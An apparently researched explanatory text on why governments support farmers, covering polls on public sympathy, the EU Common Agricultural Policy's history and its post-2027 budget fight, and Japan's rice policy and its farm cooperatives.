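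The model in this tradition is the family farm, which one household runs and does most of the work on. The Homestead Act of 1862 gave American settlers 160 acres of public land if they lived on it and farmed it for five years. In West Germany, a 1955 law committed the government to raising farmers' living standards to those of comparable occupations, while the communist East was pushing its farmers into collectives.

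In Britain, a government committee under Lord Justice Scott argued in 1942 that farming was the only way to preserve the traditional look of the countryside, which made farmers the caretakers of a national heritage. In Japan, writers before the Second World War had treated farming as the root of the nation, an idea called *nōhonshugi*. The land reform of the late 1940s cut the share of farmland worked by tenants from nearly half to about a tenth, so most farmers came to own their fields.

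Agrarianism helps explain why governments subsidise farmers and not florists, another small group that would be cheap to help. It also lets a politician defend a subsidy without mentioning anyone's income. But it doesn't explain when the subsidies began. After Jefferson's book, Americans admired farmers for nearly 150 years before Congress began large-scale price support in 1933, and South Korea's policies still disadvantaged farmers in the 1960s.

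### What people tell pollsters

The European Commission regularly polls Europeans about farming in its Eurobarometer surveys. The latest, from May and June 2026, covered 26,456 people in all 27 member states. According to Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru*, 95 percent said that agriculture and rural areas were important for Europe's future, and 70 percent agreed that the Common Agricultural Policy (CAP), the Union's farm policy, benefits all citizens and not only farmers. Agroportal reports that 76 percent agreed with the statement about the CAP in 2020, up 15 points from 2017. The 2020 survey took place during the pandemic and moved some interviews online, so part of that increase may come from the change of method.

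Here are the results of questions that come closer to policy, with an American popularity rating for comparison:

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 2026 | Is EU support for farmers' incomes too low, about right or too high? | 29% too low, 55% about right, 8% too high |
| EU, autumn 2007 | Should the EU keep its existing farm tariffs and quotas? | 50% for, 36% against |
| Japan, February 2009 | Refuse freer farm imports to protect farming, or accept them to keep up manufacturing exports? | 55% refuse, 38% accept |
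| United States, March 2009 | Would cutting farm subsidies be right or wrong? | 44% right, 43% wrong |
| United States, August 2025 | How do you view the farming industry? | 60% positive |

The three older results come from Naoi and Kume's *Explaining Mass Support for Agricultural Protectionism* (2011), and the last comes from Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*. The results suggest that people are less generous when a question mentions giving something up. The American question about cuts came during a recession and split the public evenly, although most Americans like farmers.

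Farming came first among the 25 industries in Gallup's 2025 poll of more than 1,000 adults. Its rating rose from 58 to 69 percent in the first year of the pandemic (Gallup 2020) and has since ranged from 57 percent in 2022 to 64 percent in 2024. Republicans rated farming 23 points higher than Democrats did. But popularity is not enough to win a subsidy. Computers scored 59 percent in 2025 and restaurants 52, and neither industry has anything like the price guarantees that Congress gives to corn and wheat.

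Pollsters seldom tell people what farm support costs them. The CAP's budget is roughly €120 a year per EU inhabitant, and it's hard to say how knowing this would change the answers, since some people would find it a lot and others would have guessed more. In 2026, 71 percent of Europeans had heard of the CAP but only 10 percent said they knew its details, so most of those who called the support "about right" were judging an amount they didn't know.

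The 2026 survey asked people whether they would pay 10 percent more for farm products with a smaller carbon footprint, and 57 percent said yes. The share who would actually pay more is probably lower, because answering yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to paying. In the same survey, 55 percent named reasonable food prices as a main priority for EU farm policy, slightly more than the 53 percent who named a fair standard of living for farmers, according to The Brussels Times' *Public backs EU farm subsidies but expects climate action and fairer prices*.

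The same article reports that 93 percent of people think the CAP delivers a stable food supply, but that seems to be the share who called a stable supply important. Calea Europeană puts the share who think the CAP delivers one at 78 percent. The difference matters because almost everybody wants enough food, whatever they think of the policy. Sixty percent of Europeans thought the CAP was delivering reasonable food prices.

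Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Γεωργία* (2026) reports that 82 percent of Greeks said farm policy benefits everyone, though only 35 percent thought it works well for shoppers. Only 52 percent thought it gives farmers an acceptable standard of living. Many Greeks evidently approve of farm policy without thinking it works well for shoppers, or even for farmers.

### Photographs of offices, factories and rice fields

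Polls can't show why people support farm protection. Megumi Naoi and Ikuo Kume tried to find out with an online experiment on 1,200 Japanese adults in December 2008, when the news was full of lay-offs. They divided the sample at random into three groups of 400. One group saw photographs of an office, a car factory and a rice field, to make them think as producers. Another saw photographs of a supermarket, an electronics shop and a clothes shop, to make them think as consumers. The third group saw no photographs. Everyone then said whether they thought the growth in food imports was good or bad.

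In all three groups, more than half of respondents called food imports bad, about twice as many as said so of imports in general. Only 0.7 percent of the sample farmed, so very few were defending their own jobs. The shopping photographs made no difference, but the work photographs raised opposition to food imports by 9 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.5.

Naoi and Kume considered two explanations for public support of farmers. People might feel sorry for farmers, whom many Japanese picture as working hard for low pay. Farm households in Japan have in fact had higher incomes than the average employee's household since 1975, but farmers still ranked low in surveys of occupational standing into the 1990s. Or people might see their own insecurity reflected in a declining industry, which the researchers call projection.

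The results seem to favour projection. Among respondents who thought it would be hard to find another job at similar pay, opposition to food imports rose from 49.8 percent without photographs to 64.2 percent after the work photographs. Among those who felt secure, it fell from 58.6 to 50.9 percent. Among temporary workers, it rose by 17.6 points. The opposition of these insecure workers is surprising because they would gain from cheaper food. People who associated producers with "sweat" reacted no more strongly than others.

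But the case for projection is weaker than Naoi and Kume suggest. When they tested all the influences together, job insecurity had a significant effect at the usual 5 percent level in only one of four regressions. Respondents with relatives in farming moved by 15.5 points, about as much as those with insecure jobs, which looks more like sympathy than projection. The producer photographs also included a rice field, while the consumer photographs did not, so some people may have been thinking about farmers rather than their own jobs.

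Farmers' relatives may matter more than the researchers suggest. In this sample, 37 percent had family members who farmed at least part-time, more than fifty times the share who farmed themselves. Relatives can remain a large part of the electorate for a generation or two after farmers have become a tiny part, so farmers' influence would still decline, but more slowly than their numbers.

The shopping photographs didn't include prices, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to the cost. In an American experiment on trade in general, published in 2006, the political scientist Michael Hiscox found that people who first read that trade destroys jobs were 17 percent less likely to favour more trade. Reading that trade creates jobs and lowers prices had no effect. If people respond the same way to arguments about food, an opponent of farm tariffs who talks about cheaper groceries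 will have a harder time persuading them than a farm leader who talks about lost livelihoods. But both experiments measured opinions minutes after the prompt, so they don't show whether the effect lasts until an election.

### Does home-grown food make a country safer?

Farm groups have an argument that appeals even to people with no sympathy for farmers. They say a country should pay to keep its own farms going, as it pays for an army in peacetime, because people can't put off eating and a war or an export ban can cut off imports.

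Producing food at home does protect a country against some dangers, and it helps most when imports stop for a long time. Britain imported most of its food before the Second World War and ploughed up millions of acres of grassland once the war began. Its experience also shows that a country needs the capacity to grow more food in an emergency, which may not require growing that much all the time.

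Storing grain is usually a cheaper way to prepare for short import interruptions than growing it at home. Suppose a country eats 10 million tonnes of grain a year, which it can import at 200 a tonne or grow at 300. Growing half of it at home costs an extra 500 million a year. Importing everything and keeping 5 million tonnes in store costs 150 million a year, made up of 50 million in interest at 5 percent and 100 million in storage at 20 a tonne. If imports stop for six months, the store covers the whole need and home farms cover half. The two supply the same amount over one year, but over two years the farms supply 10 million tonnes and the store only 5 million. The case for subsidising production therefore depends on how likely a very long interruption is.

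In the 2026 Eurobarometer, 46 percent of Europeans named extreme weather and climate change among the main risks to food security. Growing more food at home does little to reduce this risk, and relying on home farms alone would increase it. Trade is better protection against bad harvests because drought rarely hits every exporter in the same year. Many Europeans seem to recognize this, as 76 percent agreed in 2024 that the Union's trade agreements help to diversify markets and supplies of farm products (European Commission, 2025).

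Events since 2020 have strengthened the argument in some respects. Several governments restricted food exports early in the pandemic. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the two countries supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports. India banned most wheat exports that year and many rice exports in 2023. Countries that relied on imported food learned that sellers may refuse to sell. But rich importers could still get grain by paying more, and the worst effects fell on poor countries.

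The same events showed how much domestic food production depends on imports. European fertiliser makers cut output in 2022 because gas was too expensive, and in 2026 Europe.bg reported that geopolitical tension and supply disruptions had again pushed up fertiliser prices across Europe. A farm that needs foreign gas, fertiliser or animal feed is only partly a domestic source of food. Import barriers can also make a shortage worse. Japan protects its rice growers more than almost any other country does, yet the shop price of rice there roughly doubled between early 2024 and early 2025.

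Food security also justifies much less than governments pay for. It might justify grain stores, seed banks and keeping land in good condition, but it can't justify paying Americans to grow cotton or giving the largest payments to the farms with the most land.

In 2026 only 16 percent of Europeans said that food security in the Union had got worse over the past ten years, while 38 percent said it had improved. So there is little sign that fear of shortage explains why Europeans approve of farm support, although the shocks gave farm groups a better argument.

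### How much sympathy explains

People who mildly like farmers rarely choose a candidate based on farm policy, but farmers often do. Politicians who see that most voters like farmers learn that helping them is safe. Public sympathy may therefore only permit the support, while the pressure for it comes from farmers themselves. Polls would look much the same if sympathy caused the support, so they aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

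The distribution of farm payments is better evidence of whether public sympathy drives the policy. BEUC's *The Common Agricultural Policy (CAP)* (2025), a survey by European consumer organisations, found that consumers want the money to go mainly to small and medium-sized farms and to young farmers, and that current spending doesn't match this. BEUC campaigns on the subject, but its finding fits the old agrarian ideal of the family farm. If public sympathy were driving the policy, a fifth of recipients would be unlikely to get four fifths of the direct payments. Sympathy for small farmers seems instead to protect a system that pays large ones more.

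Public opinion can also change while policy stays the same. In 2024, 56 percent of Europeans called farm support about right, ten points more than in 2022, according to The Cattle Site's *Eurobarometer survey shows strong support for the Common Agricultural Policy*. The Union had set its 2021–27 farm budget before either survey, so the change in opinion can't have caused that level of spending, though it could affect the next budget.

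Officials and lobbies use opinion polls to argue for the EU farm budget. The European Parliament's *Future of agriculture and the post-2027 common agricultural policy* (2025) lists the 2024 Eurobarometer among the documents behind its position. The Commission, which runs the farm policy, commissions the poll and writes the press release. The Brussels Times' *European Commission downplays animal welfare in survey on agriculture* criticised how the Commission presented the 2024 results. Mediafax's *Ce cred cu adevărat europenii despre fermieri și mâncarea* reports that after the 2026 survey the agriculture commissioner, Christophe Hansen, said the results showed the Commission was in line with citizens, and that the Commission is using them as the basis for a campaign to promote "European food".

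American farm groups also draw broad conclusions from Gallup's ratings. The Idaho Farm Bureau's *Farming again leads national Gallup poll* takes the 2025 result as a sign that Americans don't blame farmers for high food prices, though Gallup's question didn't cover this. Pork Business' *In a World of 51-49, One Sector Isn’t Close* calls farming a clear leader in public trust based on 25 years of the same ratings.

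These polls don't show how much of the public's sympathy comes from such publicity. Naoi and Kume come closest to testing this. They asked respondents whether they had heard and talked about four topics that Japanese politicians and media use to promote domestic food, including the national self-sufficiency rate and a scandal over poisoned Chinese dumplings. The quarter who knew all four were no more opposed to food imports than the rest. This suggests that slogans persuade fewer people than lobbies hope, although by 2008 the message may already have reached everyone in some form.

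## The European Union's Common Agricultural Policy

Since the 1960s most European farmers have received their main support through the Common Agricultural Policy (CAP), which their governments share. The CAP is a useful test of explanations for farmers' political power, because the people who set the support, pay for it and receive it often live in different countries.

### Guaranteed prices

In the Treaty of Rome of 1957, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to abolish tariffs among themselves. Each already propped up its farmers with its own prices and import controls, so wheat and butter couldn't move freely until a common system replaced the six national ones. France wanted buyers for its grain, and West Germany for its manufactures. The six countries' farm ministers agreed the first common rules in January 1962, and common grain prices followed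 in 1967. These were lower than West Germany's had been, so the six compensated West German farmers for the difference from their shared budget.

Grain importers paid a levy that covered the gap between the world price and a minimum import price, so the levy rose whenever the world price fell. Public agencies guaranteed a floor price by buying any grain that farmers couldn't sell for more elsewhere. Exporters received a refund that covered the gap between the world price and the higher home price.

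Suppose the home price is 150 a tonne and the world price is 100. If the six countries grow 90 million tonnes and use 100 million, they import 10 million, and the levy brings in 500 million. If better seed and more fertiliser raise the harvest to 120 million tonnes, they have to export 20 million, and the refunds cost 1,000 million. Farmers get the same help per tonne in both cases, but the policy now costs money instead of raising it.

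Between the 1960s and the 1980s, farmers could sell any quantity at the guaranteed price, while Europeans ate only slightly more each year. By 1986, public warehouses held more than a million tonnes of butter.

The ministers who set the prices each spring had little reason to hold them down, because they were spending a common budget. Suppose a country pays 10 percent of that budget and produces 25 percent of the butter. If a higher butter price costs the budget 100 million, the country's taxpayers pay 10 million and its dairy industry gets about 25 million. Every country had some product for which this was true, so the ministers could agree on a package that raised most prices. Spending on farm markets rose from about 11 billion ecu (the accounting currency before the euro) in 1980 to about 18 billion in 1984. By then it had almost used up the revenue that the member states allowed the common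 budget to raise.

### Six reforms

Ministers limited milk first because dairy took around 30 percent of farm spending. In 1984 they gave dairy farms quotas based on past deliveries and charged a heavy levy on milk above them. They were under pressure from the revenue limit, which governments could raise only if all of them agreed. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, refused to raise it until Britain got a lasting rebate, because Britain had few farmers and paid in far more than it got back. Dairy farmers kept their high price, and many could sell or lease the quotas they had received free. The quotas were introduced for five years but lasted until 2015.

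In 1992 Ray MacSharry, the Irish member of the European Commission (the Union's executive) in charge of farming, sought to cut guaranteed prices. Stores were filling up again, and the United States was demanding lower export refunds in the Uruguay Round of trade talks. The ministers agreed to cut the guaranteed grain price by about a third over three years. In return, growers received a yearly payment per hectare, based on the price cut and the average yield in their region. All but the smaller growers had to leave 15 percent of their arable land idle to get it. MacSharry had proposed full compensation for small farms and partial compensation for large ones, but the ministers compensated both in full. Grain prices in the mid-1990s stayed higher than the ministers had assumed, so many growers received money for losses they hadn't suffered.

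Agenda 2000, which the heads of government agreed in Berlin in March 1999, again cut guaranteed prices and compensated farmers with payments, but less generously. Countries with millions of small farms, above all Poland, were waiting to join, and the Union could not afford to extend the old prices to them. The guaranteed price fell by another 15 percent for grain and 20 percent for beef, and higher payments made up for only about half of the grain cut. The farm ministers had already accepted a 20 percent cut for grain, but Jacques Chirac, the French president, persuaded the other leaders to reduce it and postpone the dairy cuts. The deal also combined investment grants, environmental schemes and other rural spending in a "second pillar", which national governments have to co-finance.

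In 2003 Franz Fischler, an Austrian and the second agriculture commissioner after MacSharry, broke most of the link between payments and production. New trade talks were under way, and payments that didn't depend on output were easier to defend in them. Eastern enlargement was a year off, and the mad cow crisis had damaged farming's reputation. In the basic version, each farm's new payment equalled its average subsidy in 2000–02, so a farmer who had fattened cattle in those years could give them up and still receive the payment. France and some other countries kept part of the old link because they feared that farmers would stop producing in poorer regions.

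By 2013 politicians struggled to justify paying someone for what a farm had grown in 2001. Eastern members, whose farmers got less per hectare, wanted more equal payments, and environmental groups wanted something in return for the money. Under "greening", 30 percent of direct payments came to depend on growing several crops, keeping permanent grassland and leaving part of the larger arable farms to wildlife. The 30 percent came out of existing payments, and most farmers already met the conditions or were exempt, so they had nothing new to do for the money. The European Court of Auditors estimated in 2017 that greening had changed practices on only about 5 percent of the Union's farmland.

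Since 2023 each government has run the policy through its own strategic plan, which draws on a common list of measures and needs the Commission's approval. Governments had complained for years about detailed rules from Brussels, and the Commission wanted farming to help meet its climate targets. At least a quarter of direct payments was to go to "eco-schemes", which pay farmers for voluntary environmental practices, mostly out of existing money. In 2024, after protests, the Union loosened several conditions that apply to all payments.

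Compensation shrank over time. Growers got full compensation in 1992 and about half in 1999, and later reforms mostly attached new conditions to money that farmers already received. In 2002 EU leaders also capped market spending and direct payments until 2013. The cap could rise by only 1 percent a year, generally less than inflation, while the Union took in twelve new members.

### Who decides

Agriculture ministers write the detailed rules in their own branch of the Council, the body where national governments meet. Officials in a Special Committee on Agriculture prepare their meetings, whereas ambassadors with wider duties prepare most other ministers' business. Finance, consumer and environment ministers therefore have little direct part in the bargaining.

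The ministers' agreement of 26 October 2026 on the rules for after 2027 shows how a government can protect payments to its farmers. Romania wanted to keep paying its farmers a national top-up, and its minister called permission to do so an essential condition for his support. According to caleaeuropeana.ro's *România a obținut includerea ajutoarelor naționale tranzitorii post-2027 în poziția de negociere*, he got it. Agroinformacion's *Así es el nuevo acuerdo de la UE sobre la PAC* (2026) reports that the ministers then agreed unanimously. They left the difficult subjects, including the total budget and any cap on payments to large farms, to the heads of government.

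Those leaders set the Union's spending limits for seven years at a time, and each has a veto. If they can't agree, the treaty extends the final year's limits. This lock-in is stronger than the one in national legislatures, because 27 governments must agree to a cut.

Each leader usually defends the national net balance, which is what the country receives from the budget minus what it pays in. Suppose a farm scheme costs 1,000 million, and a country pays 5 percent of the budget and receives 8 percent of the scheme. Ending the scheme would save its taxpayers 50 million and cost its farmers 80 million, so its leader would oppose the change even if he thought the scheme useless. A country that pays 20 percent and receives 13 percent would gain 70 million. Because an improvement in one country's balance worsens another's, every cut or increase leaves some government with a veto worse off. Net-balance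 accounting should therefore freeze farm spending in euros rather than make it grow, and inflation then reduces its real value.

The accounting also leads to special deals. Britain's rebate was the first, and Agence Europe (2026) reports that leaders still had to settle the future of rebates for Germany, Sweden, Austria, Denmark and the Netherlands in June 2026. Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, used the same reasoning in November, when she refused a budget in which Italy would "give more to receive less".

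Copa-Cogeca represents national farm unions and farm cooperatives in Brussels. Its two halves date from 1958 and 1959, when the Commission was designing the policy and wanted a single partner to talk to. The Commission has consulted it in permanent advisory groups ever since, and its leaders have customarily met the minister who chairs the Council. Despite this access, Copa opposed both MacSharry's price cuts and Fischler's decoupling and failed to stop either. It probably had more influence over the terms of those reforms than over whether they happened.

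Until 2009 the European Parliament could only give an opinion on farm laws. The Lisbon Treaty, which took effect that December, gave it equal power with the ministers over those laws. It also gave Parliament a vote on the seven-year budget, which it can accept or reject but not amend. Most of Parliament's voters don't farm, but its agriculture committee, which attracts members from farming regions, leads on farm law and helped to weaken greening in the 2013 reform. Ministers weakened it too, so the old procedure might have produced a similar result. The treaty's clearer effect is to give opponents of a cut one more place to block it.

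### The plan for after 2027

On 16 July 2025 the Commission proposed merging the CAP with regional development, fisheries and several other funds. Each government would receive one sum and write one national plan for spending it. The EU's total budget would grow to almost €2 trillion for 2028–34, but more of it would go to defence, industry and research. The farm commissioner, Christophe Hansen, said that the original idea had not included even a separate farm regulation and that somebody had to fight for it.

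The proposal guaranteed €295.7 billion for farmers and some fisheries support, 24 percent less than the €387.8 billion for the CAP in 2021–27. The Irish agricultural economist Alan Matthews, in CAP Reform's *The Commission’s CAP budget proposal in the next MFF*, put the like-for-like cut at about 15 percent, because the guarantee covers only payments to farmers, not other rural spending. Governments may also add to this minimum from the rest of their national plans. Members of Parliament's agriculture committee gave Hansen a very hostile reception, and one called the result the "Uncommon Agricultural Policy".

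The merger would also change who makes the decisions. Researchers at IDDRI, a French policy institute, argued that ministers for European affairs and other parliamentary committees would take over many decisions from farm bodies, which could weaken the farm unions close to those bodies. Matthews was less convinced, pointing out in CAP Reform's *Further reflections on CAP governance and budget* that heads of government had always decided the budget, and that farm ministers and the agriculture committee would still design the main payments. He seems to be right about the formal rules, but inside each country the farm minister would now have to compete with colleagues who want the unearmarked money for roads or training.

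Parliament rejected the merged fund in autumn 2025 and threatened to vote down the whole budget, according to IDDRI (2026). In November the Commission changed the plans to reassure members about farm and regional money, "yielding to pressure" according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of EU Council includes European Commission’s revisions to national plans*. But by December the governments had accepted the merged structure. Farm interests then tried to limit the merger instead of stopping it, and to move articles back into the farm regulation that their own committees control.

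A trade dispute led to the next concession. In early January 2026 Cyprus, which was chairing the Council, invited farm ministers to a meeting to reassure Italy and other hesitant governments about the trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur. In a letter of 6 January, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen offered to let governments spend part of their frozen reserves from 2028 if the money went to farming or rural areas. The Commission valued this at €45 billion. Matthews calculated in CAP Reform's *The likely size of the CAP budget in the next MFF* (2026) that the CAP could then match its 2021–27 level in euros. Seven countries would exceed it without further bargaining, while Denmark, Austria and Ireland would almost certainly fall short. He warned that a smaller total budget would also mean a smaller farm budget.

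Later drafts cut the total budget but kept the farm guarantee. Euronews published *Seventeen EU leaders sign letter urging bloc to protect farm funding* on 3 October 2026. A week later Ireland, which was chairing the Council, proposed cutting the budget by €141 billion but kept the €293.7 billion guaranteed to farmers. On 21 November António Costa, who chairs the leaders' summits, proposed cutting the total by about 10 percent and kept the guarantee. He also reserved for farming at least 10 percent of what remained in the national plans after certain deductions. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports Matthews's estimate that this brings the guaranteed sum to about €343 billion. Costa's text helped large farms too, by raising the Commission's proposed cap on each farmer's basic income payment from €100,000 to €300,000 a year.

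Despite the concessions and the guarantee, Costa's draft would leave governments with less unearmarked money for topping up farm payments. It takes about €30 billion out of the national plans, according to Agroinformacion's *La última propuesta para los presupuestos europeos rebaja aún más los recortes*.

France rejected the draft EU budget because it did too little for farm incomes, and Germany rejected it because it spent too much (Yeni Safak's *France rejects Costa's EU budget compromise over farmers' incomes*). The leaders met on 26 November 2026 but did not reach a deal. The Irish Times' *EU leaders ‘light years away’ from landing deal on union’s €1.5 trillion* (2026) describes a large group of southern, central and eastern countries defending farm and regional funding, and a smaller group of net payers that includes Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and the Nordic states. Denmark and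 Austria are in the second group although their farmers stand to lose more than most, so their governments seem to give more weight to their net contributions than to the farm lobby. A summit in late December is meant to settle the budget before the French presidential election in spring 2027, and talks between ministers and Parliament on the farm rules are due to start in January.

If the leaders don't agree in time, the limits for 2027 continue. Farming would then keep roughly €55 billion a year, compared with €49 billion under Costa's guarantee. The payments would still need a temporary law, as they did in 2021 and 2022, but governments that want to protect farm money have less reason to fear a failed summit than those that want a new kind of budget.

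### Survival or substantial cut

| Date | Farm policy's share of the EU budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s | About 70% | Nearly all of it price support |
| 2013 | 40% | Mostly direct payments |
| 2021–27 | 32% | €387.8 billion of €1,221 billion |
| 2027 | Under 29% | €57.1 billion of €199.7 billion, including some environmental spending outside farming |
| 2028–34, Costa's draft | 19% | €343 billion guaranteed of €1,781 billion |

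The 2013 share comes from Anderson and colleagues, the 2021–27 amounts from CAP Reform, and the 2027 amounts from The Brussels Times' *EU strikes deal on €211.5b 2027 budget amid taxpayer burden concerns* (2026). Much of the steep fall happened because the Union took on other tasks, so the share of the Union's income that goes to the CAP is a better measure. That share is about 0.32 percent in the current period and would be about 0.22 percent under Costa's draft if no government added anything.

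Farm groups call the draft a substantial cut. The Spanish farm union ASAJA, quoted in Agroinformacion's *El Consejo Europeo insiste en aprobar unas cuentas*, calculates that direct payments would fall by 10 percent and rural development by 50 percent after inflation. Copa-Cogeca puts the overall cut at more than 20 percent. Both are lobby groups, but a rough calculation comes close to Copa-Cogeca's figure. The guaranteed €343 billion is 7 percent less than the €370 billion that governments were allotted for 2021–27. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, inflation would reduce its value by another 13 percent over seven years, for a total real cut of about 19 percent. Governments can shrink that cut with the early reserve money or other top-ups, but the farm groups' estimates seem to assume that they mostly won't.

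Support to producers has shrunk as well as changed form, falling from nearly 40 percent of farm receipts in the late 1980s to the 16.4 percent that the OECD reports for 2022–24. Changes in world prices account for part of that fall. But the Union also stopped guaranteeing prices far above the world level, and after 1992 it replaced only part of what farmers lost.

This interpretation still fits the politics of the reforms. No reform ended support for a major group of growers without giving them something in exchange, and payments that began in 1992 as compensation for a price cut still exist, in altered form, more than thirty years later. Support shrank slowly after it moved from shop prices to a published budget, where it was more visible. It should have collapsed then if rational ignorance had been its main protection.

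Which farmers lost support also depends on whether payments are measured per hectare or per farm. Payments per hectare have lost value to inflation in most of western Europe. But Eurostat counted 5.3 million fewer farms in 2020 than in 2005, a fall of 37 percent, while the CAP's budget did not fall in euros. The average payment per farm therefore rose by more than inflation. Most of the farms that disappeared were tiny and had received little, so the average overstates what a typical surviving farm gained. The clearest gains went to farmers who took over their neighbours' land, because the payments came with the land.

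## Rice, farm cooperatives and the ruling party in Japan

Japanese farmers have mostly needed to persuade one party, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), whereas European farmers have to win support through a budget that many governments share. The LDP has governed Japan for all but about four years since 1955. Farmers influenced it through a single network of cooperatives, now called Japan Agricultural Cooperatives (JA). The party and the cooperatives both owed much of their strength to rice.

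### Small owners with one customer

Under the Food Control Act of 1942, a wartime rationing law, farmers had to sell their rice to the state at a price the state set. Many were tenants who handed over a large part of their crop as rent. In the postwar land reform, the government bought most of the rented land from landlords and sold it to these tenants. Inflation soon made the price of the land trivial. Most families ended up with about a hectare, and a 1952 law made it hard to build up large farms.

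The Food Control Act stayed in force for half a century after the war, so about six million farm households sold their main crop to the same buyer at a price politicians set. Olson thought clashing interests and distance made farmers hard to organise, but nearly all Japanese farmers grew rice and wanted the same thing from the same ministry.

The ministry could not collect rice from six million households by itself. Officials had set up the forerunners of the cooperatives by law and given them the job of distributing rice, as Maclachlan (2014) describes in *The Electoral Power of Japanese Interest Groups*. The post-war cooperatives took over that job. They had local, prefectural and national levels to match the ministry's. They also had a near monopoly on handing out special loans and subsidies, so in practice a farmer had to join.

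Farmers delivered their rice to the cooperative, which paid them through accounts at its own bank. They also bought fertiliser and machinery from it, often on credit, and insured their homes and lives with it. Japanese law lets few other organisations combine banking with trade. The political scientist Aurelia George Mulgan describes the cooperatives as a lobby, an arm of the administration, a supplier of votes and a giant business. The American farm bureaus that Olson described also sold insurance to keep their members, but unlike the Japanese cooperatives, they never ran the government's main farm programme.

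### Votes for the Liberal Democrats

The LDP had little organisation of its own in the villages. Under the multi-member districts used until 1994, each of its candidates needed a personal block of supporters, and cooperative leaders could provide one. George Mulgan, whom Maclachlan quotes, describes how the leaders passed requests to vote for a candidate to the hamlet and then to the head of the household, who directed his family's votes.

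Business associations gave the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) money, but they had few local branches and couldn't bring out voters. At their peak the cooperatives gathered more than a million votes for the candidates they sponsored in upper house elections. In return, LDP politicians defended the rice price and kept out imports. In the 1980s and 1990s some farmers withheld their support, staying home on election day to protest against freer farm trade.

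### Paying for rice, then paying for less of it

From 1960 the government set the rice price by a formula meant to give growers an hourly return like that of city workers. The price roughly doubled in eight years. Farmers grew more rice while consumers ate less as they got richer, and by 1970 the state held a surplus of about 7 million tonnes. It had also been selling rice to shoppers for less than it paid farmers.

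The government could have cut the price. Instead it began paying farmers around 1970 to leave paddies unplanted or grow something else, a policy called *gentan*, or acreage reduction. Cutting the crop raises the price a great deal because people eat almost as much rice when it gets dearer. Suppose farmers grow 1,000 tonnes on 200 hectares, and each 1 percent cut in supply raises the price by 4 percent:

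| | All land planted | A tenth of the land taken out |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 1,000 tonnes | 900 tonnes |
| Price per kg | 200 yen | 280 yen |
| Farmers' receipts | 200 million yen | 252 million yen |

Shoppers pay 52 million yen more for 100 tonnes less rice. But each farmer does better if the others plant less and he doesn't. A farmer with one hectare takes in 1.26 million yen if he leaves a tenth of it unplanted and 1.4 million if he plants it all. If planting the last tenth costs him 60,000 yen, he is 80,000 yen better off planting it. The government therefore has to pay him at least that much to take part, so the public pays through taxes as well as higher rice prices. The government also made some subsidies depend on whether the whole village met its target, so neighbours policed each other, and the farm cooperatives (JA) helped to run the scheme.

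The government stopped assigning production targets in 2018, the year usually given as the end of *gentan*. But according to the OECD, it kept paying farmers to switch paddies from table rice to wheat, soybeans or rice for animal feed. For high-yielding feed rice the payment reached about a million yen a hectare, close to what a hectare of table rice sold for, so the incentive to grow less table rice hardly changed.

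This would not work with an open border, because traders would import the missing 100 tonnes. In the Uruguay Round, which ended in 1993, Japan refused to replace its import ban on rice with a tariff and accepted a growing import quota instead. It switched to a tariff in 1999. The quota is 682,200 tonnes of milled rice a year, or about 770,000 tonnes before milling. The government buys this rice and sends most of it to food factories and feed mills. Inoue's *Rice at a Crossroads*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that at most 100,000 tonnes are sold as table rice.

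Importers pay a tariff of 341 yen a kilogram on rice above the quota. Kazuhito Yamashita, a former agriculture ministry official and one of JA's best-known critics, points out that when Japanese rice cost 250 yen a kilogram, foreign rice would have cost more even if the exporter had given it away.

### Why JA needs many small farms

A hectare of paddy yields about five tonnes, worth 1.25 million yen at 250 yen a kilogram, and most of that goes on machinery, fertiliser and other costs. So most rice households have long lived on wages from offices, factories or building sites and farmed at weekends. According to Maclachlan, part-time farmers outnumbered full-time ones by nearly three to one in the early 2000s.

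Suppose a valley has 500 hectares of paddy. If 500 families farm one hectare each, the local cooperative has 500 bank accounts, 500 households to insure and perhaps 1,500 votes to offer a candidate. If 20 families farm 25 hectares each, the valley may grow as much rice, but the cooperative has only 20 customers, each large enough to bargain with a fertiliser wholesaler or sell directly to a supermarket.

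This difference matters most in JA's banking business. Part-time farmers deposit their salaries and pensions with JA, and sometimes the money from selling a paddy to a house builder. JA's deposits come to roughly 100 trillion yen, far more than farmers want to borrow. Much of the surplus goes to the Norinchukin Bank, the network's central bank, which invests it in world markets. The bank lost about 1.8 trillion yen on foreign bonds and other holdings in the year to March 2025. Profits from finance and insurance cover much of what local cooperatives lose on farm business.

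A high rice price keeps small farms in business, because their costs per kilogram are much higher than those of large farms and many would lease out their land if the price fell. JA's commission on sales also depends on the price. In 2009 the rival Democratic Party of Japan promised income payments to all commercial farmers, including part-timers, and these payments soon took up a quarter of the farm budget. But JA feared that they would lower prices and its own profits, and in 2012 most of its political branches backed the LDP. This is good evidence that JA's interests can differ from its members', although JA also disliked the Democrats' support for a Pacific trade agreement.

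### A weaker lobby

George Mulgan's *Electoral Determinants of Agrarian Power* (1997) already traced the fall in the number of farm voters, rural constituencies and farm politicians in the Diet, Japan's parliament. The farm vote has shrunk by about 60 percent since 1985, according to Lam and Lim's *Japan’s 2025 Upper House Election and Leadership Change*. The 1994 electoral reform also made organised groups less valuable to the parties.

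In upper-house elections since 2001, people have been able to vote for an individual on a party's national list, so the votes for the farm cooperatives' preferred LDP candidate give a rough measure of what they can deliver. Maclachlan collected the figures:

| Election | Votes for the farm candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 166,070 | Won |
| 2004 | 118,540 | Lost |
| 2007 | 449,182 | Won |
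| 2010 | 80,381 | Lost |
| 2013 | 338,485 | Won |

Even the highest of these totals is less than half the earlier million. The number of farmers fell steadily and the voting rules stayed the same, so neither can explain the swings. In 2010 JA declined to officially endorse the LDP's candidate and let its branches decide. The lobby's unity therefore matters as much as its size, and a divided lobby can recover. In 2012, when most branches backed the LDP again, the party won 100 of 120 rural and semi-rural seats, up from 46 in 2009.

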